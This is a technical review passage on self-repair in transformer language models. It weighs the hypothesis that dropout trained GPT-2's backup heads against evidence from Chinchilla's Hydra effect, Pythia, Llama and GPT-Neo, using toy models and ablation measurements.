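Spreading a function over different layers lowers the penalty, since each layer gets its own random draws, but the penalty is already very small. If a head's contribution of 1 is spread evenly over the 768 entries of the layer's output, its penalty is 0.111/768, or about 0.00014. Moving half of the contribution to another layer would lower the penalty by about 0.00007.

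Dropout on the attention weights gives more support to the second premise. A head that copies a name from a single token passes the whole contribution through one weight and incurs the full 0.111. Two heads that each copy half together incur 0.056. But a single head could achieve the same reduction by reading the name from two tokens, provided that an earlier head had already copied it to the second one. Dropout on attention weights therefore favours reading the name more than once, whether with several heads or with one.

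An observation by Srivastava and colleagues also complicates the second premise. In their networks trained to reproduce images, dropout at a rate of one half lowered the average activation of hidden units from about 2.0 to about 0.7, and few units were strongly active on any given image. If dropout simply spread each function over more units, one would expect more of them to be active at once. Spreading is still compatible with this result, because a weakly active unit with a large weight can contribute, but the activations alone would suggest the opposite.

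### Why spreading a function does not repair it

Even if dropout does spread a function over several components, the third premise does not follow. When dropout removes a unit on one training step, the update changes the weights of the remaining units. The network uses those new weights on every later pass, whether or not the first unit is there, so the remaining units learn to contribute more all the time. To contribute more only when the first unit is missing, a component must sit in a later layer, where the removal changes its input, and must have another source for whatever was lost.

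The original theory of dropout was about hidden units in the same layer, which can't react to one another's absence. Srivastava and colleagues compared such units to conspirators, and argued that ten plots of five people each would probably cause more havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts. The small plots do better because each can succeed without the others, even though nobody in one plot takes over when another fails.

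Dropout scales up the surviving activations during training, by a factor of 1.11 at a rate of 0.1. A surviving unit gets the same factor whether or not dropout removed any of the others, so the scaling does not compensate for the loss of particular units.

Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Several arrangements could make a network robust to the loss of a part, and this formula gives very different results for them.

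Suppose two units each add 0.5 to a logit, for a total of 1. Ablating one lowers the logit by 0.5, which equals its direct effect, so self-repair is −0.5 − (−0.5) = 0. If ten units each add 0.1 instead, ablating one lowers the logit by only 0.1, and self-repair is still 0. The second network is more robust than the first because it spreads the same total over more units, so each one matters less.

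**Dormant backup.** McGrath and colleagues describe this case with a toy model. An input u reaches a first component, which writes x = u. A later component then adds f, so the output is y = x + f, where

f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

With u = 1, the first component writes 1 and the later one writes nothing. Setting x to 0 makes the later component write 1, so the output stays at 1. The logit does not change and the direct effect falls by 1, so self-repair is 0 − (−1) = 1. The later component can compensate only because f depends on u as well as on x.

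**Negative feedback.** Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that adds −0.7x in response, leaving 0.3x. With x = 1, zero-ablating the early component also removes the later one's response, so the logit falls from 0.3 to 0. Self-repair is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7. The ablation removes the pair's entire contribution, but the formula gives a large self-repair because the early component's direct effect was much larger than the pair's net effect. In McGrath and colleagues' toy version, which they call erasure, the later component writes −x. The output is then 0 before and after the ablation, and self-repair is 1, the same as for the dormant backup.

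This works only if the later component is responding to the earlier one. Rushing and Nanda point out that a third component further upstream could cause both the 1 and the −0.7. In that case, ablating the earlier component leaves the −0.7 in place, so the logit falls from 0.3 to −0.7 and self-repair is 0.

Wang and colleagues use another toy example in discussing how to check that an account of a circuit is complete. Two identical circuits run in parallel, and a final OR step outputs the answer if either circuit has found it. Removing one circuit therefore doesn't change the output. If neither circuit writes to the logit itself, neither has a direct effect on it, so measured self-repair is 0 even though the output is fully protected against removing one circuit.

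| Arrangement | Logit before | Logit after ablation | Direct effect lost | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared load, 0.5 + 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dormant backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative feedback, 1 and −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Opposition from a common cause, 1 and −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Two circuits and an OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty on concentrated contributions leads most directly to shared load, which scores 0. Dropout could plausibly favour the OR arrangement too, since at a failure rate of one in ten, both circuits would fail together only one time in a hundred. The OR arrangement also scores 0. So the first two premises could both be true, and a network could become much more robust to losing its parts, without any measured self-repair.

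The argument from dropout does not extend to negative feedback, which dropout should discourage. Suppose that dropout acts on each component's output as a whole, as it roughly does for a head that reads one token. A single component that adds 0.3 to the logit then has a noise variance of 0.010. A pair that adds 1 and −0.7 has the same total effect, but its variance is 0.166, about 17 times as much, because the noise grows with the size of each contribution and does not cancel. Yet the two negative name movers, which weaken when the name movers are gone, account for 39% of the repair on the name task in GPT-2 small. Whatever makes those heads useful must outweigh the extra noise, so their part in the repair is hard to attribute to dropout.

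The argument is also in tension with the theory of co-adaptation. Srivastava and colleagues hypothesised that under dropout a hidden unit can't rely on specific other units to correct its mistakes, but in self-repair, later components correct for the failure of an earlier one. The backup in the toy model is also useful only in combination with the component it backs up, because if it always wrote u, the output would be 2u whenever that component was working. This is close to what Hinton's group defined in 2012 as co-adaptation, which dropout was meant to prevent.

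### How dropout could produce self-repair

The third premise can still be true under some conditions. The illustrative model below is not a published result, and it is designed to be as favorable as possible to the dropout hypothesis.

McGrath and colleagues' toy backup would not work during training with dropout, because it writes u unless x is exactly u. With dropout on the attention weights, a head that reads one token writes 0 on one pass in ten and 1.11u on the other nine, so x never equals u. On those nine passes the backup would add u, bringing the output to 2.11u. McGrath and colleagues offer the function only as a stylised sketch, but a usable backup therefore has to respond in proportion to what is missing.

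Let an upstream component write u(1 + e), where e is the noise from dropout and averages zero. Let a later part read the stream, compare what it finds with u, and add a fraction g of the difference. The sum is

u(1 + e) + g(u − u(1 + e)) = u(1 + (1 − g)e)

The noise is now multiplied by 1 − g. For a head that reads one token, e is −1 on one pass in ten and +0.111 on the rest. With g = 0.7, the output is 0.7u instead of 0 when e is −1, and 1.03u instead of 1.11u otherwise. The variance falls from 0.111u² to 0.010u². The dropout penalty is this variance, so it favors developing the later part.

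After training there is no dropout, so e is 0 and the later part writes nothing, which makes it look like a dormant backup. Zero ablation sets e to −1. The output falls from u to gu, the direct effect falls by u, and self-repair is −(1 − g)u − (−u) = gu. At g = 0.7, the model repairs 70% of the damage. So g controls both how well the later part damps noise in training and how much it repairs after an ablation. A response proportional to the amount removed also fits what Gong and colleagues saw in GPT-2 small, where the backup heads' output grew step by step as the name movers weakened.

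This argument requires a second path that carries u to the later part. If the stream were the only source, the later part could not distinguish a weakened u from one that was small to begin with. The name task has such a path because "Mary" remains in the text, where any later head can attend to it. Other functions may lack one. If a head is the only component that computes some intermediate result, no later component can restore it.

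It also matters how noisy the second path is. Suppose first that the later part gets a second copy of u that has been through dropout of its own, and so reads u(1 + e′). The output becomes

u(1 + (1 − g)e + g·e′)

The variance is lowest at g = 0.5, where it is half of what one component alone would have. But two components that each write 0.5u produce u(1 + 0.5e + 0.5e′), which matches the self-repairing network's output on every pass. Ablating the first component also reduces the output to 0.5u in both networks. The networks differ only in the first component's direct effect and the amount of self-repair, which are 0.5u and 0 when the components share the load, and u and 0.5u in the self-repairing network. Training depends only on the output, so in this case dropout does not favor the network that repairs itself.

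The result is better for the dropout hypothesis if the noise on the second path only scales the correction. This could happen with a head that attends to "Mary" more strongly when the stream lacks a push towards "Mary". Dropout may remove that attention weight, but the head would have written little anyway unless something upstream had failed. The correction is then g(u − x)(1 + e′), and at g = 1 the output is u(1 − e·e′), which has a variance of 0.111 × 0.111 × u², or about 0.012u². Two components that share the load equally have a variance of 0.056u², and it would take nine to reach 0.012u².

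So in one arrangement, a backup does much better than sharing the load. This arrangement resembles how the backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied. Helmbold and Long's proof that the best network under dropout can contain a chain of standby units also suggests that dropout can favour backups, though it applies to a much higher dropout rate and a very simple task. These results don't show that gradient descent would find the arrangement in a real language model, where a head's behaviour on one kind of sentence has to fit with its work on all the others.

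### The size of dropout noise compared with an ablation

The fourth premise depends on which of GPT-2's kinds of dropout one considers. Dropout on the layer outputs is a poor imitation of ablation. A head's direct effect is a sum over the 768 entries of its output. If every entry contributes equally, and dropout multiplies each by an independent factor with variance p/(1 − p), the standard deviation of the direct effect as a share of its size is

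√(p/(1 − p) / 768) = √(0.111/768) = 0.012

At a rate of 0.1, this kind of dropout therefore changes the head's direct effect by about 1.2% on a typical pass. An ablation changes it by 100%, or 83 standard deviations, so a network that has learned to compensate for this dropout has not been trained on changes as large as an ablation.

Assuming an even spread tends to underestimate the noise. In practice the entries differ in size and some lower the token's logit, so the sum is small compared with its terms. If the cosine of the angle between the head's output and the direction that raises the logit is only 0.2, the noise is roughly five times as large, about 6% of the direct effect, which is still far smaller than the change an ablation causes. The same calculation holds for an MLP neuron, whose output also passes through dropout as part of a 768-entry sum.

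Even where dropout does remove whole units, its benefits may not come from the removal. Srivastava and colleagues replaced the usual factor, which is either zero or a fixed number, with a random factor drawn from a bell curve with the same average and variance, so units almost never dropped out completely. The networks did at least as well. Their error rate was 0.95% on handwritten digits, compared with 1.08% for ordinary dropout, and 12.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, compared with 12.6%. This suggests that networks trained with dropout learn to tolerate noise in general, of which the dysfunctional parts that Wang and colleagues mention are one extreme form.

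Dropout on the attention weights is much closer to an ablation. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, a widely used implementation of GPT-2, has an optional mask that switches off chosen heads, which amounts to zero ablation. The mask multiplies the same attention weights as dropout, one step later. It removes all of a head's weights, while dropout removes only some. This difference matters a great deal for a head that spreads its attention over twenty tokens but hardly at all for a head that attends to one. Because the code applies dropout after normalising the weights to add up to 1, dropping a weight shrinks the head's output instead of shifting its attention to another token.

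The name movers come close to this description, although their attention to the right name averages 0.59 rather than 1. If each failed 10% of the time, at least one of the three would have failed to read the name on 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of training passes. The ablation that revealed the backup heads removed all three at once, and something similar would have happened on only 0.1% of training passes.

A rough calculation can estimate how much those rare passes would have mattered to training. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the name movers contributed 2.52 to a logit difference of 2.57. The calculation assumes that each of the three contributed a third of that 2.52, or 0.84, that nothing compensated when one failed, and that "Mary" and "John" were the only possible answers. It ignores the scaling-up of the surviving weights. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right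 name.

| Name movers that lose their reading | Share of passes | Logit difference | Loss | Share of the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 2.57 | 0.07 | 0% |
| One | 24.3% | 1.73 | 0.16 | 73% |
| Two | 2.7% | 0.89 | 0.34 | 25% |
| Three | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.67 | 2% |

The last column gives each case's share of the total loss added by dropout of the name movers' readings. Nearly three quarters comes from passes in which just one of the three heads fails. Only 2% comes from passes in which all three fail, the case that resembles the experiment. If dropout did train the backup heads, it would mostly have trained them to fill in for one missing name mover, and their response to the loss of all three would be an extrapolation.

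All three heads would still have failed together many times during training. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues) describes training the first GPT model on batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 33,000 predictions per step. If one prediction in a thousand depended on three such heads, all three would have failed together about once every 30 steps. But training reduces the average loss, so only the 2% matters, however often the case comes up.

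Standard dropout almost never has the same effect as ablating a whole attention layer. Even if each of the twelve heads attended to a single token, all twelve would lose their input at once in only about one in a trillion passes. Structured dropout removes whole heads or layers during training, which would make the fourth premise true by design. Experiments with it are therefore a fairer test of the hypothesis than experiments on GPT-2.

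### What is left of the argument

A narrower version of the argument still holds. Dropout on the attention weights favors later heads that step in when an earlier head fails to read a token, as long as the later heads can read the same token. This version makes more specific predictions than the original two sentences. Repair by other heads should be stronger for heads that read one token than for heads that spread their attention. It should be weak for MLP layers, whose neurons are never dropped. A model trained with dropout only on its layer outputs should show little more of this repair than a model trained without dropout.

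The narrower argument also gives no reason to think that dropout is necessary. In the illustration, e stands for any disturbance that a later part can detect and correct, and dropout is only one possible source. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent itself may occasionally break a component during training. This "natural dropout" would make robustness useful even if no one deliberately added noise. Their conjecture relies on the third premise as much as the original hypothesis does, and would need the same second path.

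## The Hydra effect in Chinchilla, a model trained without dropout

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported self-repair in a language model trained without dropout. They were trying to automate ablation studies, not test the dropout hypothesis, when they noticed that the network's computations changed as they ablated one component after another. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer could take on a larger role. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They acknowledge in a footnote that the name is loose, because the model still ends up weaker on average.

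### The model and the prompts

The model belongs to the Chinchilla family, which DeepMind introduced in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It has the same architecture and training set-up as the original, but only about 7 billion parameters and proportionally less training data. Each of its 32 layers has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. DeepMind trained it without dropout, and without stochastic depth or layer dropout, which skip whole layers at random. Skipping layers during training would have prepared the model for the ablations in this experiment far better than GPT-2's dropout could.

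Chinchilla's design is close to GPT-2's. It follows an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, which *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes as the GPT-2 architecture with simpler normalisation and a different way of encoding token positions. But the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla is more than fifty times the size of GPT-2 small, and DeepMind trained it on different text.

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 unfinished factual statements as prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". They say the prompts came from Counterfact, a dataset for testing edits to a model's knowledge. But Known-Facts, another file of facts, which Ahmad and colleagues used, also has 1,209 records, so the prompts may have come from there.

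### Comparing the layers before and after an ablation

McGrath and colleagues measured effects at the last position of each prompt, where the model predicts the next token. They tracked the logit of the token that the intact model rated most likely, and proceeded as follows:

1. Run the prompt through the intact model and record the direct effect of all 64 layers (32 attention and 32 MLP) on the top token's logit.
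2. Replace one layer's output at the last position with its output on a different prompt, and let the later layers respond.
3. Record the direct effects of all 64 layers on the same token again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with replacements from 15 alternative prompts and average the results.
5. Compare each layer's direct effect before and after the ablation.

Layers before the ablated one can't change, because information only flows forward. The ablated layer's own direct effect falls to roughly zero on average. Any other difference is a response to the ablation. McGrath and colleagues add these responses up:

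compensatory effect = sum over later layers of (direct effect after − direct effect before)

Suppose the ablated layer contributed 2.0 to the logit and the later layers together contribute 1.4 more than before. The logit falls by 0.6, so the later layers have made up for 70% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda later used the same formula for self-repair, except that theirs also counts any repair from the final normalisation.

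The ablation changes a layer's output only at the last position, so the model's computations at earlier positions, including those at the name "Honus Wagner", stay intact. A later attention layer can still use them, which provides the kind of second path that a backup needs.

### Ablating attention layer 18

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, which had a large direct effect on the top token. The direct effect of attention layer 20 then grew substantially, while those of the other later attention layers hardly changed.

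The MLP layers responded differently. In the intact model, several late MLP layers lowered the logit of the top token, and after the ablation they still lowered it, but by less. McGrath and colleagues called this behaviour erasure and suggested that these layers remove information written by earlier layers. On this account, the late layers lower the logit less after the ablation because there is less information to remove.

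They had picked layers with large direct effects for these examples, and described the evidence at this stage as "largely anecdotal". The evidence also can't show whether the other attention layers ignore what layer 18 writes. Layer 20 might restore both the lost contribution to the logit and the information that later layers need, so those layers would not have to change. Testing this would require ablating both layers together.

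### Every layer and every prompt

McGrath and colleagues then ablated each of the 64 layers on each of the 1,209 prompts. For each attention layer, they fitted a line relating the layer's direct effect on a prompt to the compensatory effect of ablating it. The slope measures how much of each extra unit of direct effect the later layers make up for, and the variance explained measures how consistently they do so across prompts.

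The relation was tightest at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. If we know how much layer 23 contributed on a prompt, we can therefore predict the later layers' response quite accurately, though the 92% is not the share of the loss that the model recovered.

The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so ablating these layers still did some damage. McGrath and colleagues estimate that compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers, where the effects were strongest. The relation was weak at both ends of the network. Early layers have almost no direct effect to compensate for, though ablating them does a lot of damage, and the last layers have few layers after them that could compensate.

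The kind of response also changed with the depth of the ablated layer. When an early layer was ablated, later attention layers contributed considerably. By layer 22 the MLP layers' response was much more predictive, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers that suppressed the top token less than before the ablation.

The study's best-known number, the 92%, mostly doesn't measure the Hydra effect in the strict sense of a later attention layer growing in importance. The closest parallel in Chinchilla to GPT-2's backup heads is the growth of layer 20 and the attention response to earlier ablations. McGrath and colleagues plot this response but don't report its share of the 70%.

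### What the result disproves

McGrath and colleagues say they "disprove" Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that dropout was responsible for self-repair. Whether they succeed depends on what the hypothesis claims.

If the dropout explanation is that language models repair themselves only because of dropout, one model that repairs itself without dropout refutes it. Chinchilla is a good counterexample because the effect is large and because DeepMind also trained it without techniques that skip whole layers, so the effect can't be attributed to some other kind of random removal during training.

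Wang and colleagues wrote about the compensation they had found in GPT-2 small. If the claim is only that dropout produced the backup heads in that model, self-repair in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout, does not contradict it, because self-repair may have different causes in different models.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes a similar problem in experiments on network components. Researchers usually test whether a component causes an effect by removing it and checking whether the effect disappears. If several components are each sufficient, the effect survives the removal of any one, so the test misses them. The same reasoning applies to training methods. Chinchilla's self-repair shows that dropout isn't necessary, but dropout may still be sufficient to cause self-repair in other models.

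Still, the Chinchilla result weakens the case that dropout causes self-repair in GPT-2. Suppose that dropout, if it works as proposed, always produces self-repair. If only one in ten models trained without dropout repaired themselves, finding self-repair in GPT-2 would raise the odds in favour of the dropout explanation tenfold. If nine in ten did, it would raise the odds by only about 11%. We can't infer the true proportion from one model, but Chinchilla makes a low one much less plausible. Chinchilla is also similar to GPT-2, so whatever causes self-repair in Chinchilla was probably present in GPT-2 too.

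The result also leaves open whether dropout strengthens self-repair. GPT-2 small kept 89% of its logit difference on the name task when Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers, while Chinchilla's later layers restored about 70% of the drop caused by ablating one layer. The first figure is a share of the model's whole score, and the second is a share of the drop alone. The kinds of ablation differed too, so comparing the figures doesn't show how much dropout contributes.

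### Whole layers and single heads

Rushing and Nanda point out that McGrath and colleagues studied only one set of factual prompts and ablated entire layers. DeepMind's earlier model of about the same size had 32 heads in each attention layer, so ablating a layer is a much larger intervention than ablating three heads and might cause responses that losing a single head would not. This matters little for the claim that self-repair requires dropout, because a response to a large ablation is still self-repair. Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair when they ablated single heads on ordinary text, including in models trained without dropout.

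Measuring a whole layer can't isolate the contribution of its backup heads. A layer's direct effect is the sum of its heads' direct effects, so it can grow because some heads write more in favour of the top token or because others write less against it. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains four of the backup heads and the negative head 10.7. Ablating the name movers in layer 9 changes the direct effects of both kinds of head, and a measurement of the whole layer would add these changes together.

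The growth of layer 20 in Chinchilla could therefore come from backup heads, from negative heads that relax, or from both. McGrath and colleagues did not look inside the layer. They list finer-grained analysis as a next step and ask whether the same heads act as replacements on different prompts. If the growth came entirely from negative heads, Chinchilla would show that self-repair does not need dropout, but we still would not know whether backup heads do.

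### Recalling facts and copying names

The two tasks also differ in where the answer comes from. On the name task, it is in the prompt, and a head only has to find and copy it. "Baseball" does not appear in the prompt about Honus Wagner, so the model has to retrieve it from its weights.

Chinchilla may still be relevant to GPT-2's backup heads, because the two models' tasks may be more alike than they look. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, summarise earlier studies of factual recall as finding that layers gradually add recalled facts to the model's representation of the subject. If so, information about baseball may already be present at the position of "Honus Wagner" by the middle of the network. Attention layers 18 and 20 could then both fetch it from there, much as several heads in GPT-2 small can fetch "Mary". McGrath and colleagues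 did not test this.

A narrower version of the dropout hypothesis also remains possible, because the Chinchilla experiment tested factual recall, not copying a name from the prompt. Dropout might be the only source of backups for name copying, while factual recall has some other safeguard. There is no evidence for this, however, and it would require two explanations for effects that look alike.

### One effect with two possible causes

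"Self-repair" refers to any way that later components make up for the loss of an earlier one, and these ways may have different causes. McDougall and colleagues found two of them in GPT-2 small, where backup heads copy the right name more and negative heads suppress it less. In Chinchilla, the attention layer whose effect grows may correspond to the backup heads, and the MLP layers whose suppression weakens may correspond to the negative heads.

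Dropout was a plausible explanation for backups but a poor one for opposition, which it should discourage. Self-repair by the MLP layers at layer 23 would therefore hardly surprise someone who thinks dropout creates backups, which limits what the experiment refutes.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is only one mechanism. They varied the strength of a true-or-false signal in four newer language models and measured how much each of 81 later units (neurons or similar small parts) contributed to the verdict. They fitted the contributions with a straight line,

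contribution = a + γλ

where λ is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone, and a and γ are fixed for each unit. For 68 of the 81 units, γ was reliably different from zero, and for 52 of those it was negative, so the unit's contribution rose as the signal weakened. The lines also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the same law, all with a negative γ.

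They conclude that apparent repair is the release of opposition that was already present. The straight line is good evidence against a backup that switches on only when a signal fails completely, but a negative γ doesn't show that a unit opposed the answer in the intact model. If a is 0.3 and γ is −0.2, the unit contributes 0.1 when the signal is intact and 0.3 when it is gone, so it supports the answer throughout. Gong and colleagues saw the backup heads behave this way as a group. Ahmad and colleagues do show units that oppose the verdict at first in the four newer models, but for GPT-2's heads, the slope alone cannot distinguish opposition from a backup that responds gradually.

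McGrath and colleagues' straight-line fits don't settle this for Chinchilla either, because they compared prompts on which a layer's direct effect happened to be large or small, whereas Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal itself on matched prompts.

Limited evidence suggests that dropout affects opposition between layers. Patrawala and colleagues compared what adjacent layers write into the residual stream in seven families of models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer tended to write partly against the layer just before it. When they scaled the earlier layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition rose and fell roughly in proportion. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be the reason, and note that Phi-3 is based on Llama 2 but has dropout after its attention and MLP layers, as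 GPT-2 does.

They did not test this, and GPT-2 small's negative heads show that it has some opposition between layers. But if dropout does discourage opposition, it might reduce one source of self-repair while increasing another. Total self-repair could then be the same in models trained with and without dropout, even though dropout had changed both sources.

### Universality

McGrath and colleagues suggest that self-repair may be an instance of universality. The idea comes from *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues, which makes the speculative claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". If self-repair is universal in this sense, its cause must lie in something the models share, such as the transformer design or the task of predicting text, and not in a training option that only some developers use.

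In 2023 the evidence for this came from two kinds of model and two tasks, which is suggestive but limited. Gong and colleagues have since tested their method on eight models outside the GPT-2 family, with six different architectures. They removed some of the heads that continue repeated patterns in a text, then used the method to find other heads that mattered more as a result. In all eight models, adding these heads to an incomplete account of the circuit improved it more than adding random heads did. These heads improved it more than the next-best heads of the same type, a harder comparison, in only five models. The test shows that other heads commonly gain importance after a removal, but it is weaker evidence that these are specialised backups.

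There is also much better evidence that self-repair is universal than that any one mechanism for it is. Models of many kinds recover part of what an ablation removes, but Patrawala and colleagues found no opposition between adjacent layers in two of the seven model families they studied. Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single mechanism.

Even if self-repair appears in every transformer, it could be stronger in those trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues did not vary dropout, and their "natural dropout" conjecture keeps the idea that models learn robustness by losing some of their parts.

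## GPT-2 compared with GPT-Neo, Pythia and Llama

If dropout strengthens self-repair, models trained with it should repair themselves more than models trained without it. Researchers have compared GPT-2 with several model families trained without dropout, though rarely to test this prediction. The first comparison, with GPT-Neo, was informal.

### Compensation in GPT-Neo

*Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* was a suggested research project on indirect object identification (IOI), the name task. According to its description, GPT-Neo is the same size as GPT-2 small but solves the task by combining MLP layers. Commenters on the project expected backup heads to depend on dropout. However, one of them, Neel Nanda, reported that Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the original name-task study, seemed to have found some in GPT-Neo. Aryaman Arora suggested in *All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies* that such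 heads might mainly do other things and just happen to help with the name task.

Conmy then looked for compensation directly. He gave GPT-Neo ten random tokens followed by the same ten, so the model could predict the second run only by looking back at the first. Induction heads do this by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and attending to the token after it, which in this sequence is nine places back.

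Four heads in layer 6 attended in this way. Ablating head 6.1 raised the loss, so it was helping. Ablating heads 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11 lowered the loss, so they were hurting the predictions on this task. But with 6.1 already ablated, ablating the other three raised the loss, so they helped when 6.1 was missing.

Conmy guessed that the model uses the outputs of heads 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11 differently with and without 6.1. The change can only occur there, because heads in the same layer don't read each other's output, so the three heads write the same thing in both cases. For example, they might lower the right token's logit directly while also supplying a signal that later heads need to copy that token. With 6.1 in place, the later heads would already have that signal, so the three heads' only visible effect would be to lower the logit. Nobody has tested this. Either way, it differs from the compensation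 by GPT-2's backup heads, whose own output changes.

Conmy's overall impression was that models trained without dropout still compensate, "just to a lesser extent". This is the most direct statement anyone has made in favour of dropout strengthening self-repair, but the comment reports changes in loss rather than direct effects, so it doesn't measure how much self-repair occurs. It also doesn't include a run of GPT-2 on the same sequences. Induction heads may be a poor test case too, since Rushing and Nanda remark that, anecdotally, they don't seem to be repaired. If so, a test on them would find little compensation in any model.

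GPT-Neo is also an unusual model. Nanda found that its token vectors share a large constant offset. The vectors have an average length of 11.4, and their mean vector has a length of 11, so nearly all of them point in a similar direction. They looked normal once he subtracted the mean. A difference between GPT-Neo and GPT-2 could come from an oddity like this one rather than from dropout.

### Single heads on ordinary text

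Rushing and Nanda made the broadest comparison. They measured self-repair in three GPT-2 models (small, medium and large), three Pythia models (160M, 410M and 1B, named after their approximate parameter counts) and Llama-7B. Their procedure was the same for each model:

1. Run the model on text from The Pile, a large collection that EleutherAI assembled for training language models, and record each head's direct effect on the logit of the token that actually comes next.
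2. Resample-ablate one head at a time and calculate self-repair from the change in that logit.
3. For each head, keep the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest, and average the self-repair over them.

The third step is there because each head matters on only a few tokens, so an average over all tokens would be mostly noise. Rushing and Nanda used a million tokens for GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and the Pythia models, which leaves 20,000 per head. They used fewer tokens for GPT-2 large and Llama-7B.

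On average, models repaired the loss of heads in many of the later layers, and this held across model sizes and families. Rushing and Nanda's combined plot of all seven models shows breakage in the early layers, where removing a head does more damage than the loss of its direct effect alone, and repair in the later ones. Pythia and Llama-7B therefore repair the loss of single heads on ordinary text. This extends the earlier result from Chinchilla, in which DeepMind's researchers ablated whole layers on factual prompts.

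It is much harder to say whether GPT-2 repairs more. Rushing and Nanda plot the averages by layer without listing the values, and they don't compare the models by dropout. Even exact values would be hard to interpret, because they are in logits. Suppose one model's head has a direct effect of 2.0 and later components restore 0.6 of it, while another model's head has a direct effect of 0.5 and later components restore 0.4. The first model shows more repair in logits but recovers only 30% of the head's direct effect, compared with 80% for the second.

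Dividing by the direct effect should solve this, but Rushing and Nanda found that it often produces extreme values because the direct effect is close to zero on so many tokens. When they needed percentages for one source of repair, they used only the top 2% of tokens and clipped every result to between 0 and 100%. They advise treating the results as a rough indication. Choices like these could easily hide or create a modest difference between model families.

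The values also vary widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda picked four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted 5,000 tokens for each. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 were repaired on average, but with a lot of scatter. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation. Head 20.14 often had a large direct effect, so it may be almost fully repaired. Rushing and Nanda conclude that a statement such as "late heads are 70% repaired" is false even within one model.

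More text would average out this scatter, but it wouldn't make the comparison between families more reliable. There are only seven models from three families, and only the GPT-2 family used dropout. If dropout had no effect and the families differed for other reasons, GPT-2 would still rank first one time in three.

### The neurons that do the repairing

The models can also be compared by how the repair happens. Rushing and Nanda chose a head with a large average direct effect in each of four models and measured how much of that effect each neuron in the last MLP layer restored. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are well matched, with 3,072 neurons per layer each, while Pythia-410M has 4,096 and Llama-7B has 11,008.

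In all four models, a few neurons accounted for a large share of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, for instance, the most helpful neuron restored at least a tenth of head 30.8's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the last layer barely change when they ablate a head. The other 40% change by small amounts that partly cancel out.

In GPT-2 small and both Pythia models, the neurons that repaired most typically had a negative direct effect before the ablation. They lowered the correct token's logit, then lowered it less after the ablation, which is negative feedback. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron fitted this description on average. GPT-2 small therefore resembles the Pythia models here, and the exception is Llama-7B, whose developers reported no dropout. If dropout gave GPT-2 a special way of repairing itself, the effect doesn't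 show in the last MLP layer. It could still show in the attention heads, where the narrower version of the dropout argument places it, but this test did not cover them.

### Heads that suppress names in Pythia

The evidence on negative heads seems at first to support the dropout explanation. McDougall and colleagues scored heads in GPT and Pythia models for suppression on the name task and on repeated random tokens. Heads that scored high on one test tended to score high on the other. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small scored highest on both, and the Pythia heads showed weaker copy suppression.

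Dropout should make suppression weaker in GPT-2, because a pair of components that work against each other suffers more from dropout noise than a single component with the same net effect. The view that dropout strengthens self-repair therefore wrongly predicts that this mechanism would be weaker without dropout. McDougall and colleagues suggest that another difference between the models, their embeddings, may explain why the strongest negative heads appeared in GPT-2 small and in Stanford's GPT models.

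Strong suppression can develop without dropout. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed the name task through the training of three Pythia models. Early on, the models got worse at it. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M chose the right name over the repeated one only 32% of the time, even though its general predictions were improving. By the end of training, its logit difference between the two names had risen from −0.75 to +3.79.

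Dahiya and Blondin traced the early failure to a group of heads that copied the repeated name ("John" in the usual example) to the output. The recovery depended largely on a head that attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit for that name. They found this head by replacing the output of each head in the fully trained model with an average, one head at a time, and choosing the head whose ablation did the most damage.

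| Model | Suppressing head | Attention to the second "John" | Fall in logit difference when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8.9 | 0.93 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-410M | 12.12 | 0.34 | 1.76 |
| Pythia-1B | 11.0 | 0.53 | 1.59 |

In Pythia-160M, the head gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. When Dahiya and Blondin copied only the head's final weights into the model from step 2,000, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85. In the larger models, the same transplant closed 68% and 41% of the gap between the early and the final model.

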